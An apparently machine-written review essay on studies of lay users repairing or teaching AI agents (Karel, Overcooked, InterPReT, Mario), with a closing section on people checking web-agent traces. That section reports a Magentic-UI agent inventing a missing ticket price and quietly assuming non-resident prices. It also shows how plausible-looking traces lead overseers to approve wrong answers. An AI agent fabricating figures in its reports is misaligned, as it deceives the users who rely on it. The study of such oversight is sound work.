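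Editing a program requires the most of the user. To write the FourCorner repair, a person has to know what a nested loop does and picture Karel walking along an edge and turning at the corner. The participants Trivedi and colleagues call non-experts lacked expertise only in this language and these tasks.

### Editing a teammate's decision tree

A decision tree is easier to read than a program because it has no loops. The agent checks a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether its partner is holding an onion, and follows the results down to a *leaf*, which contains the action to take. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit the tree of an agent they were playing with.

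The game was Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Agents trained for this game can adapt poorly to their partners. When a person playing with one published agent put an ingredient on the shared counter for it to pick up, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the pair scored nothing. When the person worked separately instead, as the agent did, the pair scored 40.

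For their own experiment, Paleja and colleagues trained tree-based agents for two kitchens. A barrier divides the first kitchen, so the cooks have to pass things to each other. In the second, the cooks can work separately, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more and are easier to make if the cooks share ingredients. After training, the researchers pruned the trees to two and three leaves. Each leaf listed actions, such as "get an onion", and their probabilities.

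The 50 participants were aged 18 to 32. They played four games in each kitchen, with the aim of scoring as highly as possible in the last one. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five groups:

- people who could edit the tree after each game;
- people whose agent retrained itself for five minutes after each game, using a model of how they had played, and then displayed its new tree;
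- people who saw the tree but could not change it;
- people who played with the same unchanging tree without seeing it;
- people who played with a neural network that had trained with a wide range of partners.

Editors could add or remove questions, choose different features for them, and change the actions or their probabilities. Their trees could be up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and they had no time limit.

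In the second kitchen, the editors' best scores were significantly higher than those of the two groups whose tree didn't change. The editors and the people whose agent retrained itself also improved from game to game. In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly, and the editors' average score dropped after the first game before recovering.

This study had the control groups that the Mario study lacked. People who saw the tree but couldn't edit it did no better than people who never saw it, so the gain in the second kitchen appears to come from being able to change the agent rather than from understanding it. But with only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

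Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score in a kitchen over all four games, which may have favoured the editors a little. Someone who makes drastic changes will have more variable scores than someone with an unchanging partner, and their bad games don't affect their best score. The improvement from game to game doesn't depend on using the best score.

Editing did not make the trees better than the neural network. In the kitchen with the barrier, the people playing with the network beat all the other groups, although several editors surpassed that group's highest score in the last two games. In the second kitchen, the network's lead over the editors was not statistically significant. The network started out stronger, having scored 403 with simulated partners to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 to 171 in the second. The comparison therefore shows that people could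 recover some of the performance lost by using a readable policy, but not what they could do with a tree as good as the network.

Every group also scored well below the 408 achieved by a simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients in the second kitchen. The best team strategy was fairly easy to describe, and the editors had plenty of time, but they failed to build an agent that followed it as well as the researchers' program did.

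Not everyone found the editor usable. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, it averaged 58, with a standard deviation of almost 28. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. Participants already familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Users can edit the tree by pointing and clicking, without writing code, but they still have to know which question belongs above which and how the agent's new behaviour will fit with their own in the next game.

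Software can do part of this work. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* describes another Overcooked agent with a readable policy tree.

In an example from this 2026 paper, an automated summariser finds the one branch that makes the agent fetch a dish too early, when it could still do useful work at the pot. The system then revises the tree. A person using such a tool might only need to approve or reject the change.

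### Advice for the structure, driving for the numbers

Most people can give driving advice, but few could say how far to turn the wheel for a given bend. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested a system that takes the advice in words and learns quantities such as the steering angle from the user's own driving. Users had to teach a simulated car to get round a race track as quickly as possible.

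A user might write "slow down before turns". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts the instructions into a policy in four steps:

1. It lists the quantities that matter, such as the car's speed and the angle of the track ahead.
2. It describes in English how they should affect the steering, gas and brake.
3. It plans each connection and decides whether it should be positive or negative.
4. It writes the policy as a short computer program with adjustable weights.

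In one generated policy, the steering was roughly

steering = w₁ × (sideways distance to the track ahead) + w₂ × (angle of the track ahead) + w₃ × (car's current heading),

with starting weights of 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. The system then adjusts the weights until the policy's actions are as close as possible to the user's:

Θ̂ = arg min_Θ Σ ‖a − π_Θ(s)‖,

where Θ is the set of weights, s is a recorded situation, a is what the user did in it, π_Θ(s) is what the policy would do, and the sum covers all the recorded driving.

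The instructions therefore determine what can influence each control, and the driving determines how much. An ordinary neural network has to learn both from the driving alone, and it can pick up accidental patterns, such as an unintended wobble. A policy with only a few connections can learn fewer such patterns.

Adding a demonstration changes only the weights, while adding an instruction makes the language model rebuild the whole policy before the system refits the weights. Users can delete old instructions and demonstrations, read an English summary of the policy, and watch the car drive from any starting position.

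Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people through flyers and a pool of research volunteers. Four did not finish, and the researchers excluded one more. The remaining 34 were aged 18 to 44, and 29 of them reported minimal or no experience in developing AI. Half used InterPReT, while the other half could only give demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone first practised with a gamepad for about four minutes on average.

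The score was the car's effective average speed:

speed = min(N_total, N_cutoff) ÷ min(t_total, t_cutoff),

where N_total is the number of tiles that make up the track, N_cutoff is the number the car has covered when time runs out, t_total is the time it takes to finish, and t_cutoff is the limit of 40 seconds. With 1,000 tiles, a car that finishes in 20 seconds scores 50. A car that covers 400 tiles and then gets stuck scores 400 ÷ 40 = 10.

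Zhu and colleagues tested each finished policy far more thoroughly than the user had. They ran it from 47 starting positions on each of ten new tracks, from 46 awkward positions on the familiar track, and twice on the familiar track with random disturbances to the controls. The Mario and Karel studies lacked this kind of test. The interval in the first row is calculated here from the published means and standard deviations.

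| Test | InterPReT's advantage in speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar track, normal start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Familiar track, awkward starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Familiar track, disturbed controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

On the familiar track with a normal start, both groups' cars averaged about 50. The advantages in the harder tests are large by comparison, but the evidence for each is only moderately strong (p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 after correction for multiple tests).

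Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed equally well in the normal test, but they treated any difference smaller than 9 as equivalent performance. By that standard, the advantages of 8.1 and 8.5 in the harder tests would not count as differences either. The results support the claim that InterPReT's policies performed better under unfamiliar conditions, but they don't establish that the two methods were equally good under familiar ones.

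InterPReT users also needed less driving. They supplied 5,455 "demonstrations" on average, compared with 9,699 in the other group. These are presumably single time steps, since no one could drive thousands of laps in half an hour. At 25 steps per second, that would be about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving.

To check that the users' instructions mattered, the researchers trained two other policies on the InterPReT group's driving. One had a structure that the language model wrote without seeing any user's instructions. The other used the instructions only to select inputs for an ordinary neural network. Both did worse than InterPReT in every test. The comparison may slightly favor InterPReT, because users chose what to demonstrate while watching its mistakes, and the other policies would have made different ones.

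Users could train as many policies as they liked. On the familiar track, each additional policy was on average about 1.2 faster than the one before it, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.0, though not every round necessarily made the car better.

Writing instructions did not make the system feel harder to use. Both groups gave it an average usability score of 27.8. This is probably a raw total out of 40, equivalent to about 69 out of 100, because 27.8 out of 100 would be very low. InterPReT users took 36 minutes on average and the others took 28. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of several minutes.

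### The participant whose car barely drove

Zhu and colleagues excluded one participant, whose car had an average speed of 7.3, because this result was more than three standard deviations below the mean. A car that only steered left would have averaged 7.7.

That is a common way to stop one extreme value from distorting a comparison of averages, but this participant should be included in any estimate of how often lay people fail to teach an agent. Of the 35 people who finished the study, one produced a car that was practically useless, and the exact confidence interval for that failure rate is from below 0.1% to about 15%. The published description doesn't identify which group the person was in, so the failure isn't evidence for or against InterPReT.

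A policy can also go wrong in ways that a lay teacher would struggle to diagnose. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a case from pilot tests. The researchers had added the car's rate of turning to the policy's inputs, and the language model connected it to the steering with an adjustable weight. That weight should have been negative, so that the car would steer against unwanted swings. But people steer in the direction the car is turning when they drive round a bend, so the fitting procedure made the weight positive, which amplified each swing and made the car wobble more.

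The advice was sensible and the driving was correct, but together they caused the fault because ordinary demonstrations could not show what the connection was for. More laps of the same kind would have reinforced the fault. Zhu concludes that the teacher has to watch the learning process closely and reason about the root cause of poor performance. A system for lay users is supposed to make that skill unnecessary.

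The starting weights offer some protection against such errors. In earlier experiments with detailed expert instructions, Zhu trained policies of the same kind to land a simulated spacecraft. They succeeded 89% of the time when the language model chose the starting weights and 70% when the weights were random. But the wobbling car shows that sensible starting weights may not be enough if the demonstrations conflict with them.

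InterPReT also can't learn to drive better than its teacher through advice alone. If someone writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the system takes their speed as the meaning of "fast". Users therefore need some skill at the task as well as the ability to describe it. Some participants who could not reliably finish a lap demonstrated one stretch of track at a time instead. Zhu notes that the method is unsuitable for tasks people can't explain in words, such as finding a path through a crowd.

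### One demonstration and one question

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), the user shows the agent what it should have done and then answers a question about why it failed. The user doesn't have to describe the task.

Suppose a household robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, and it crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner may blame the coffee table it ran into. The method has three stages:

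1. *Diagnosis.* The user demonstrates the correct behaviour once. The system then edits the scene, changing details such as colour, shape or material, until it finds a version in which the old policy would have acted as the user did. It shows the user that successful run next to the failed one.
2. *Feedback.* The user says whether the changed detail should matter. If any mug will do, the material is irrelevant.
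3. *Adaptation.* The system copies the demonstration with every available variant of the irrelevant detail, and trains the policy on all the copies.

In the first stage, the system looks for the smallest edit that works. It minimises the number of changed details, subject to

|aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t,

where aₜᶜᶠ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the user's action and ε is a small tolerance. This is the counterfactual idea behind the altered *Space Invaders* screenshots, applied to a whole run and followed by a repair.

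The question in the second stage is necessary because only the user knows the answer, and developers could not discover it by testing. Someone who asks for "the fruit" may want any fruit or specifically an apple, and the same failure needs a different repair in each case.

The user's answer can replace many demonstrations. One of the three test environments contained objects in 81 colours, so if the user says that an object's colour doesn't matter, the system can turn one demonstration into as many as 81. The other two environments were a simple navigation task and a small grid world in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

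In user experiments, Peng and colleagues found that seeing the counterfactual runs helped people identify irrelevant details significantly more accurately. Retraining then required less data and less work from users. Unlike most of the experiments on explanations, these experiments used people's diagnoses directly to repair the agent.

Experts have to do a good deal of preparation for this method. They need a list of the details that might vary, and software that can edit those details realistically in the scene. If the robot crashed because of something not on the list, such as a reflection, the system could not offer the right explanation.

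A wrong answer can also introduce new errors. If a user says that colour is irrelevant when it sometimes matters, the system will use dozens of examples to train the agent to ignore it. The agent may then fetch the glass mug correctly but later bring the wrong person's mug.

### Whether users could tell when to stop

Someone repairing an agent has to decide when it is good enough. Most of these experiments made that decision easy or removed it. People editing Karel programs could see the reward on their screens and had a time limit. The Overcooked players always played four games. In Peng and colleagues' method, repairs continue as long as the user reports a failure, so the result depends on the user noticing failures.

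InterPReT gives the best evidence, because Zhu and colleagues let participants decide when to submit their car. Participants had to test the car at least four times first, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 depending on its speed. Both groups submitted cars with similar speeds on the familiar track, which suggests that they had similar ideas of what was good enough there.

However, cars that drove similarly on that track could drive quite differently on others. Participants then rated how well they expected their car to drive. InterPReT users gave higher ratings than the other group for the familiar track (5.4 against 4.3, p = 0.04). Their ratings were also higher for new tracks, where their cars were actually faster, but that difference was not statistically significant (4.5 against 3.9).

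Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that users could not identify what made their policies work in new places, but that may be too strong. With 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in expectations. Participants also taught and tested their cars on a single track, and the bonus depended only on that track, so they had no way to find out how the cars would do on others and little reason to try.

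Anyone who watched the excluded participant's car four times would probably have noticed that it could not drive, so this participant may have known the car was bad when they gave up. A teacher who can see only one track has no such warning when the car drives well on that track but badly on the next.

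## New behaviours that users invent while repairing an agent

People who can change an agent may add new behaviours as well as repair faults. Some participants in the Mario study went beyond the three listed bugs and gave Mario behaviours he had not had before.

The changes people make in such studies fall into three kinds. A *requested repair* fixes a failure on the researchers' task list. An *unlisted repair* fixes a failure that the participant noticed but the researchers had not listed. A *style change* replaces behaviour that was already acceptable with behaviour the user prefers. In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) draw a similar distinction for the games industry between the goal an agent achieves and how it achieves it. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the "how".

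### What the Mario players made

Two of the listed bugs involved enemies near platforms. In B2, Mario tried to stomp on an enemy from under a platform, hit the platform on the way up and died because his jump went off course. In B3, he faced an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform and jumped in circles forever. The requested repairs included getting him past both spots.

The evidence that users repaired unlisted bugs is thin. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that users fixed several bugs besides the three the researchers had asked about, and also created new playing styles. Their only example is that users taught Mario to kill enemies when a platform above him limits his jump, which is nearly the same as B2. The users may have done this elsewhere in the level or found a different way to do it, but the researchers don't say so in the paper. The example may therefore be a requested repair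 that they counted twice.

The clearest style change is a patch that makes Mario kill enemies behind him. In the worked example on Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's conference poster, the patch replaces running right with a jump on the spot. In the bot's code for distances, "b" stands for "behind", so Mario had been running away from the enemy. Nothing was wrong with running right, which was certainly safe according to the bot's explanation and took Mario closer to the end of the level, but the user wanted him to deal with the enemy anyway.

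The researchers had encouraged every participant to make at least one change to suit their own taste, so the study can't show how often people would personalise an agent without that encouragement. The participants did choose what to change. The tool also made experiments quick, since a laptop needed only about 5 to 30 seconds to compute a patch.

Requested repairs can depend on taste too. In the published repair of B3, Mario stops trying to kill the trapped enemy and instead makes a fast jump to the right to progress along the level. A player who enjoys killing enemies might have kept the original goal and looked for a better angle of attack, which would also have repaired B3 but produced a different bot.

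### How closely the results matched the idea

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked participants how close the finished behaviours were to what they had envisioned. The options were "not similar at all", "some resemblance", "very similar" and "perfect match". They published the answers only as a box plot, with no average in the text and no count of how many people chose each option. Each participant gave a single answer for everything they had made, so someone whose three repairs worked perfectly but whose style change failed would have had to combine both results into one rating.

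Five of the 13 participants could not make every change they wanted. The researchers attribute this to the bot's description of the game and the time scale of its model. The description includes the nearest enemy's location but not its type, so users could not write a rule telling Mario to stomp on ordinary enemies and avoid spiky ones.

The list of goals was just as restrictive. Users could invent new occasions for killing an enemy, or new ways to start, but they could choose only from goals that an expert had already written into the reward function.

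To tell the user what Mario is trying to do, the system simulates the next two seconds of play and reports whichever part of the reward has grown the most. It compares alternative actions over the same two seconds. Neither the explanation nor the comparison would show the benefit of a plan that takes longer to pay off, such as luring several enemies together before attacking them. The researchers suggest adding transition models that work over longer periods.

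### Choosing a style from clips

Filling in a form requires users to know what they want before they start. In MarioMix, the earlier tool with 11 ready-made bots, they could watch bots play before deciding. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi divided each level into 3, 5 or 10 segments. For each segment, users watched clips of two bots side by side and could assign one of them, ask for another bot with a similar style, or play the game themselves. If they played, the tool searched for the two bots whose play was most like theirs.

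The comparison was purely statistical. For the user and for every bot, the tool recorded how often each action and each state occurred, and it calculated the mean squared difference:

d = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where uᵢ is how often item i occurs in the user's play, bᵢ is how often it occurs in the bot's, and n is the number of items. This works for broad habits, such as jumping constantly or avoiding enemies. It explains why the tool could not satisfy the developer who wanted Mario to use a turtle's shell as a weapon. Mario hits a shell by moving into it, so one kick in a run of 500 actions changes a frequency by only 0.002, and the squared difference is tiny.

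The two professional developers who tested MarioMix made bots to playtest three levels. Both preferred five segments per level, with clips of about five seconds. Eleven bots and five segments allow 11⁵, or 161,051, combinations, but each segment must use one of the same 11 styles, and the researchers acknowledge that this small set limited what users could make. When asked the same question as participants in the later study, the developers rated the match as "some resemblance" or "very similar".

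They also said that asking for similar bots had led them to styles they had not previously thought suitable for testing. The search therefore shaped at least some of what they ended up wanting. Researchers who only check whether people got what they first asked for would miss this or count it as a failure.

Sørensen, Olsen and Risi (2016), in *Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors*, had gone further by letting users breed new bots. Casual users, who needed no programming or domain knowledge, repeatedly picked the Mario behaviours they liked from a set of candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm used their choices to produce the next set of neural networks. The participants ended up with very diverse behaviours. This shows variety between users, but not that each user got the behaviour they had in mind. People who choose among candidates may be steering towards an idea or accepting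 the best of what the algorithm offers, and either could produce diverse results.

### A reward button that people used for hints

Developers of learned agents have often assumed that a person can teach an agent just by scoring its latest actions. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using a simulated robot called Sophie that had to learn to bake a cake. The 18 participants rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 out of 7, so some were far from novices. They could train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and they earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

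Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, with values from −1 to 1. They could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback and told participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

Many users still tried to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf, which makes no sense as praise for anything Sophie had done. They seem to have meant "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages were about the last object Sophie had used.

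Sophie's learning algorithm could not interpret a hint. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s, and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose all the estimates are zero, Sophie has just put down the flour, and the teacher sends +1 for the bowl. The value of putting down the flour rises to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The algorithm ignored which object the teacher had clicked on. A teacher's hint could in this way encourage a habit that nobody wanted, such as putting down the flour at the wrong moment.

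Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt Sophie was ignoring criticism, because she did not visibly react to it.

People adapted to the algorithm. Many stopped sending object messages once these appeared to have no effect, and people gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see that the rewards were helping. But the object messages they gave up would have been useful if the system had been able to use them.

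### What people told a car to do

Users can express more of an idea in words than through a reward. The 17 people who used InterPReT, the system that builds a driving policy from instructions and demonstrations, wrote an average of about 55 tokens each, or roughly 40 words. Zhu and colleagues sorted the instructions by wording, such as terse or verbose, and second person or third person. Sorting them by what they ask for better shows what the system could do with them. The last column of the table is based on the generated code that Zhu and colleagues published and the limits they describe.

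| What the instruction gives | A participant's example | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| A limit | "never leave the road" | Measure how far the car is past the edge |
| A number | "Desired speed is 70." | Use it as a target, which fitting to the user's driving may then change |
| A rule for a situation | Brake in proportion to speed when a curve with a barrier is ahead | Multiply the car's speed by the amount of barrier ahead |
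| A preferred line | Favour the middle of the road over the inside of the bend | Express it, because the policy receives sideways positions |
| A reference to the past | Slow down at corners, then return to the previous speed | Approximate it, because the policy has no memory |
| A task without a method | "Turn a corner" | Leave the method to the language model |

Zhu and colleagues present the resulting code as evidence that the system captures nuances, and it does set separate target speeds for corners and straights. But the code does not capture the reference to the past, because after a corner the car returns to a general target speed for straights, not the speed at which it had been travelling. Zhu notes in his thesis that policies of this type are stateless, meaning that they react to the current situation without remembering earlier ones. The difference would not be noticeable on a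 track where the car always drives straights at the same speed.

A few participants learned to write in the system's terms. One read a summary in which the car's target speed depended on a quantity called "border", which was 1 near a sharp corner. The participant then wrote an instruction to accelerate fully when border was below 0.4, and the system put that threshold into the code. Doing this required a readable summary but no programming experience.

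Apart from common requests such as staying on the road and slowing down for turns, most instructions appeared only once. Zhu's thesis plots them by similarity of meaning and finds no clusters. However, variety in wording overstates variety in behaviour. Two people who wrote quite different sentences about staying on the track got essentially the same formula:

off-track = (|x| − h) ÷ h, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

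where x is the car's sideways distance from the middle of the track and h is half the track's width. This quantity stays at zero until the car has crossed the edge, so other parts of the policy would have to keep it from getting there. The code shows that the system understood the topic of the instruction. It doesn't show that the finished car obeyed, and Zhu and colleagues did not count how many instructions the cars carried out.

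### Counting inventions properly

None of these studies counted new behaviours in a way that shows how often users invent them. The Mario study gives examples, but the researchers who built the tool chose them. A better study would have to establish what the user intended, whether an outsider can see the change, and whether it happens reliably.

Participants would need to describe their intention before each change, because seeing the result may change their memory of what they wanted. The Mario tool came close to recording this. Nine of the 13 participants preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions, which require the user to name the action they would have liked. A timestamped log of the questions would show what many users had in mind before they edited anything. Letting participants revise their descriptions would capture ideas that change during the work, as the MarioMix developers'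 did. The log should include abandoned attempts, since a count of successful inventions doesn't include the ideas that failed.

Two coders could then watch clips from before and after each change, in random order and without knowing who had made it or why. They would describe the difference and assign the change to one of the three kinds. Their raw agreement would be misleading if most changes were of one kind, so researchers usually correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

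κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of changes, and each calls 60% of them requested repairs, 20% unlisted repairs and 20% style changes. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so κ is about 0.64, which is respectable but a good deal less impressive than 80%.

The behaviour also has to recur, and the three successes that the Mario system requires are too few to show that it does. If the repaired bot showed the behaviour in all of 20 test situations, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would start at about 83%. Researchers should also test the old bot in the same 20 situations, since it may sometimes have behaved that way already. They could also include a group that is not encouraged to personalise the agent, to measure how much people invent when their only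 task is to repair it.

### One player's style is another player's bug

Users judge an agent by different standards, so even a perfect count of inventions would not show which ones were improvements. The player who taught Mario to kill enemies behind him presumably enjoys watching him do it. Someone trying to finish the level quickly would report the same behaviour as a bug, because Mario stops for an enemy that is no threat.

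The purpose of the agent matters as much as the user's taste. A game developer may want a reckless bot because it will stumble into parts of the level that a careful player avoids. The same bot might be useless as an opponent or companion for paying customers. It is also not always obvious which style performs better. Zhu's thesis compares a car that cut close to the inside of a pair of corners with one that stayed nearer the middle, as an InterPReT participant recommended. The second car travelled farther but got through sooner.

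These disagreements do little harm while each person has their own copy of the agent, but when several people share one, a style change by any of them affects everyone. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place. That would reduce surprises, but the next player to reach that place would still not know whether Mario was stopping on purpose. The edited explanation already gives his goal, which is to kill an enemy. If the tool displayed that goal and who chose it, the next player could tell a preference from a fault and switch the patch off.

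## Checking and debugging language-model agents

People who repaired the Mario bot or taught the simulated car could judge the result by watching it. An agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, often returns results that are harder to judge at a glance, such as a price, a list of hikes or a change to a computer program. But it is easier to inspect in one way, because it writes out its plans and reasons in ordinary English as it works. The record of its steps, reasoning text and screenshots is called its *trace*. Researchers have tested whether people can use traces to catch an agent's mistakes, but mostly with technology employees and university students, many of whom know more about such systems than the general public.

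### What the user sees

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for the user. The user types a request, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. The agent then carries out the plan by opening pages, clicking and typing.

Meanwhile, one panel lists each action with the agent's reason for it, and gives a short summary of each group of actions. Another panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens its screenshot. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible, and the user can take over the browser at any time. At the end, the agent gives a final answer and summarises how it reached it.

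Eight of the 12 people in the first experiment wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to check. Nine found the plans, text or screenshots too long or repetitive, which makes it harder to check the agent's work after being away.

### Four trips to the aquarium

The 12 participants worked for a large technology company and knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check an agent while multitasking. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

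| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes if they visited four times a year. It needs only one line of arithmetic:

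saving = 4 × (2A + Y + T) − M,

where A, Y and T are the day-ticket prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the toddler, and M is the cost of the passes. The difficulty is in finding the right prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $30, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost $250.

| Prices the agent uses | Calculation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
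| Full price | 4 × (80 + 30) − 250 | $190 |
| A guess of $24 for the youth ticket | 4 × (80 + 24) − 250 | $166 |
| A residents' discount of $5 a ticket | 4 × (70 + 25) − 250 | $130 |
| Quiet days, with $10 off each ticket | 4 × (60 + 20) − 250 | $70 |

Every figure in the last column looks plausible, so nobody could spot a mistake from the answer alone. All these complications came up in the experiment. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The aquarium's prices also varied by day. Three people noticed this, and each wanted a different fix: an average, the highest price, or weekend prices only.

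The agent also used prices for visitors from outside Washington state. Two people noticed, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for residents' prices, but the agent failed to provide them. Its default seems to have depended on the website. It consistently treated the family as non-residents on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, and as residents on the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page.

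Ten wrong results out of 12 is the combined failure rate of the person and the agent, not the share of errors that people miss. Some users noticed a problem but could not fix it or did not care to. One person saw that the agent had saved only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

Editing the plan beforehand would not have prevented most of these errors, because nobody approving the plan knew that the youth price would be missing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), as finding that involving users in planning does not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. One possible reason, judging from the aquarium task, is that the decisions that spoiled the answer came up after planning, and most were too small for the agent to interrupt anyone about.

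### Three ways to summarise a run

If the full trace is too long to read, a summary might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three designs:

- a *flowchart*, in which boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order;
- a *citation* summary, which is a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots;
- a *specification*, which is a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

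For the aquarium question, an assumption might be that the family will bring no guests.

The researchers wrote these summaries by hand to test the designs before building software to produce them. They followed the agent's own account, so they ticked a requirement on the checklist even when the trace wrongly showed it as met.

Twelve technology employees took part, eight of whom had also been in the first experiment. The agent, which used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, had already finished its work. With each design, each person judged two wrong answers and one right one, and could open the full trace at any time. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

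| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

These results don't establish a clear ranking, because each design was tested with different questions, and either the designs or the questions could explain the differences. With the specification, people had to notice that a list of five gyms near a museum in West Virginia included three that did not belong, while with the flowchart they had to recognise a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. These tests are hardly equal. The best and worst designs also differed by only six answers.

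The scoring differed too. People could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted "insufficient" as correct for some questions. Guessing at random would therefore have caught 50% of the wrong answers with the flowchart or the specification, and 67% with the citation summary. Only the specification group did better than chance. People using the other two designs tended to approve the agent's work, which is also why they did so well on the right answers.

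Reviewing the agent's work also saved little or no time compared with participants' estimates of how long the tasks would take by hand. These estimates, made before each task, averaged between 7 and 8 minutes. The scale stopped at "10+", so participants probably expected some tasks to take longer than that. The recorded checking times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so checking might be faster in ordinary use.

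### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants approved a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One participant wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

The tuna recipe task is a counterexample to this reasoning. A sensible person would open the recipe site, go to the appetizers and save those with tuna to a file. In most of the failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A summary of the main steps would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled.

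Evidence is only useful if it is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an agent is wrong half the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 85% of its wrong ones. (These figures are also invented.) Then the chance that an answer is wrong, given a reasonable-looking process, is

0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The reader initially put the chance of an error at 50%, and reading the trace barely changed that estimate. A language model can write a sensible plan for almost any everyday request, so the plan is weak evidence of whether the agent carried it out properly.

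Users can still find a mistake by examining the agent's process more closely. For one question, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant compared the steps in the flowchart with the question, instead of asking whether the steps seemed sensible, and noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

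Traces also leave out whatever the agent didn't look at. Screenshots can confirm that a price appeared on a page, but they can't show that a better source was one click away. In a later experiment, one participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. People valued the list of assumptions partly because it suggested other routes the agent could have taken.

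### Faster review, the same number of errors caught

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the specification and compared it with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers again prepared the contents by hand, following the agent's own claims.

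The participants were 12 other technology employees with some experience of agents. Each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, from an agent running GPT-5. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four. They aimed to spend no more than five minutes on each answer and could search the web freely.

The results come as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual results:

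g = (M₂ − M₁) ÷ s × (1 − 3 ÷ (4·df − 1)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the old and new interfaces, s is their pooled standard deviation, and df is the total number of results minus 2. The last factor shrinks the figure slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

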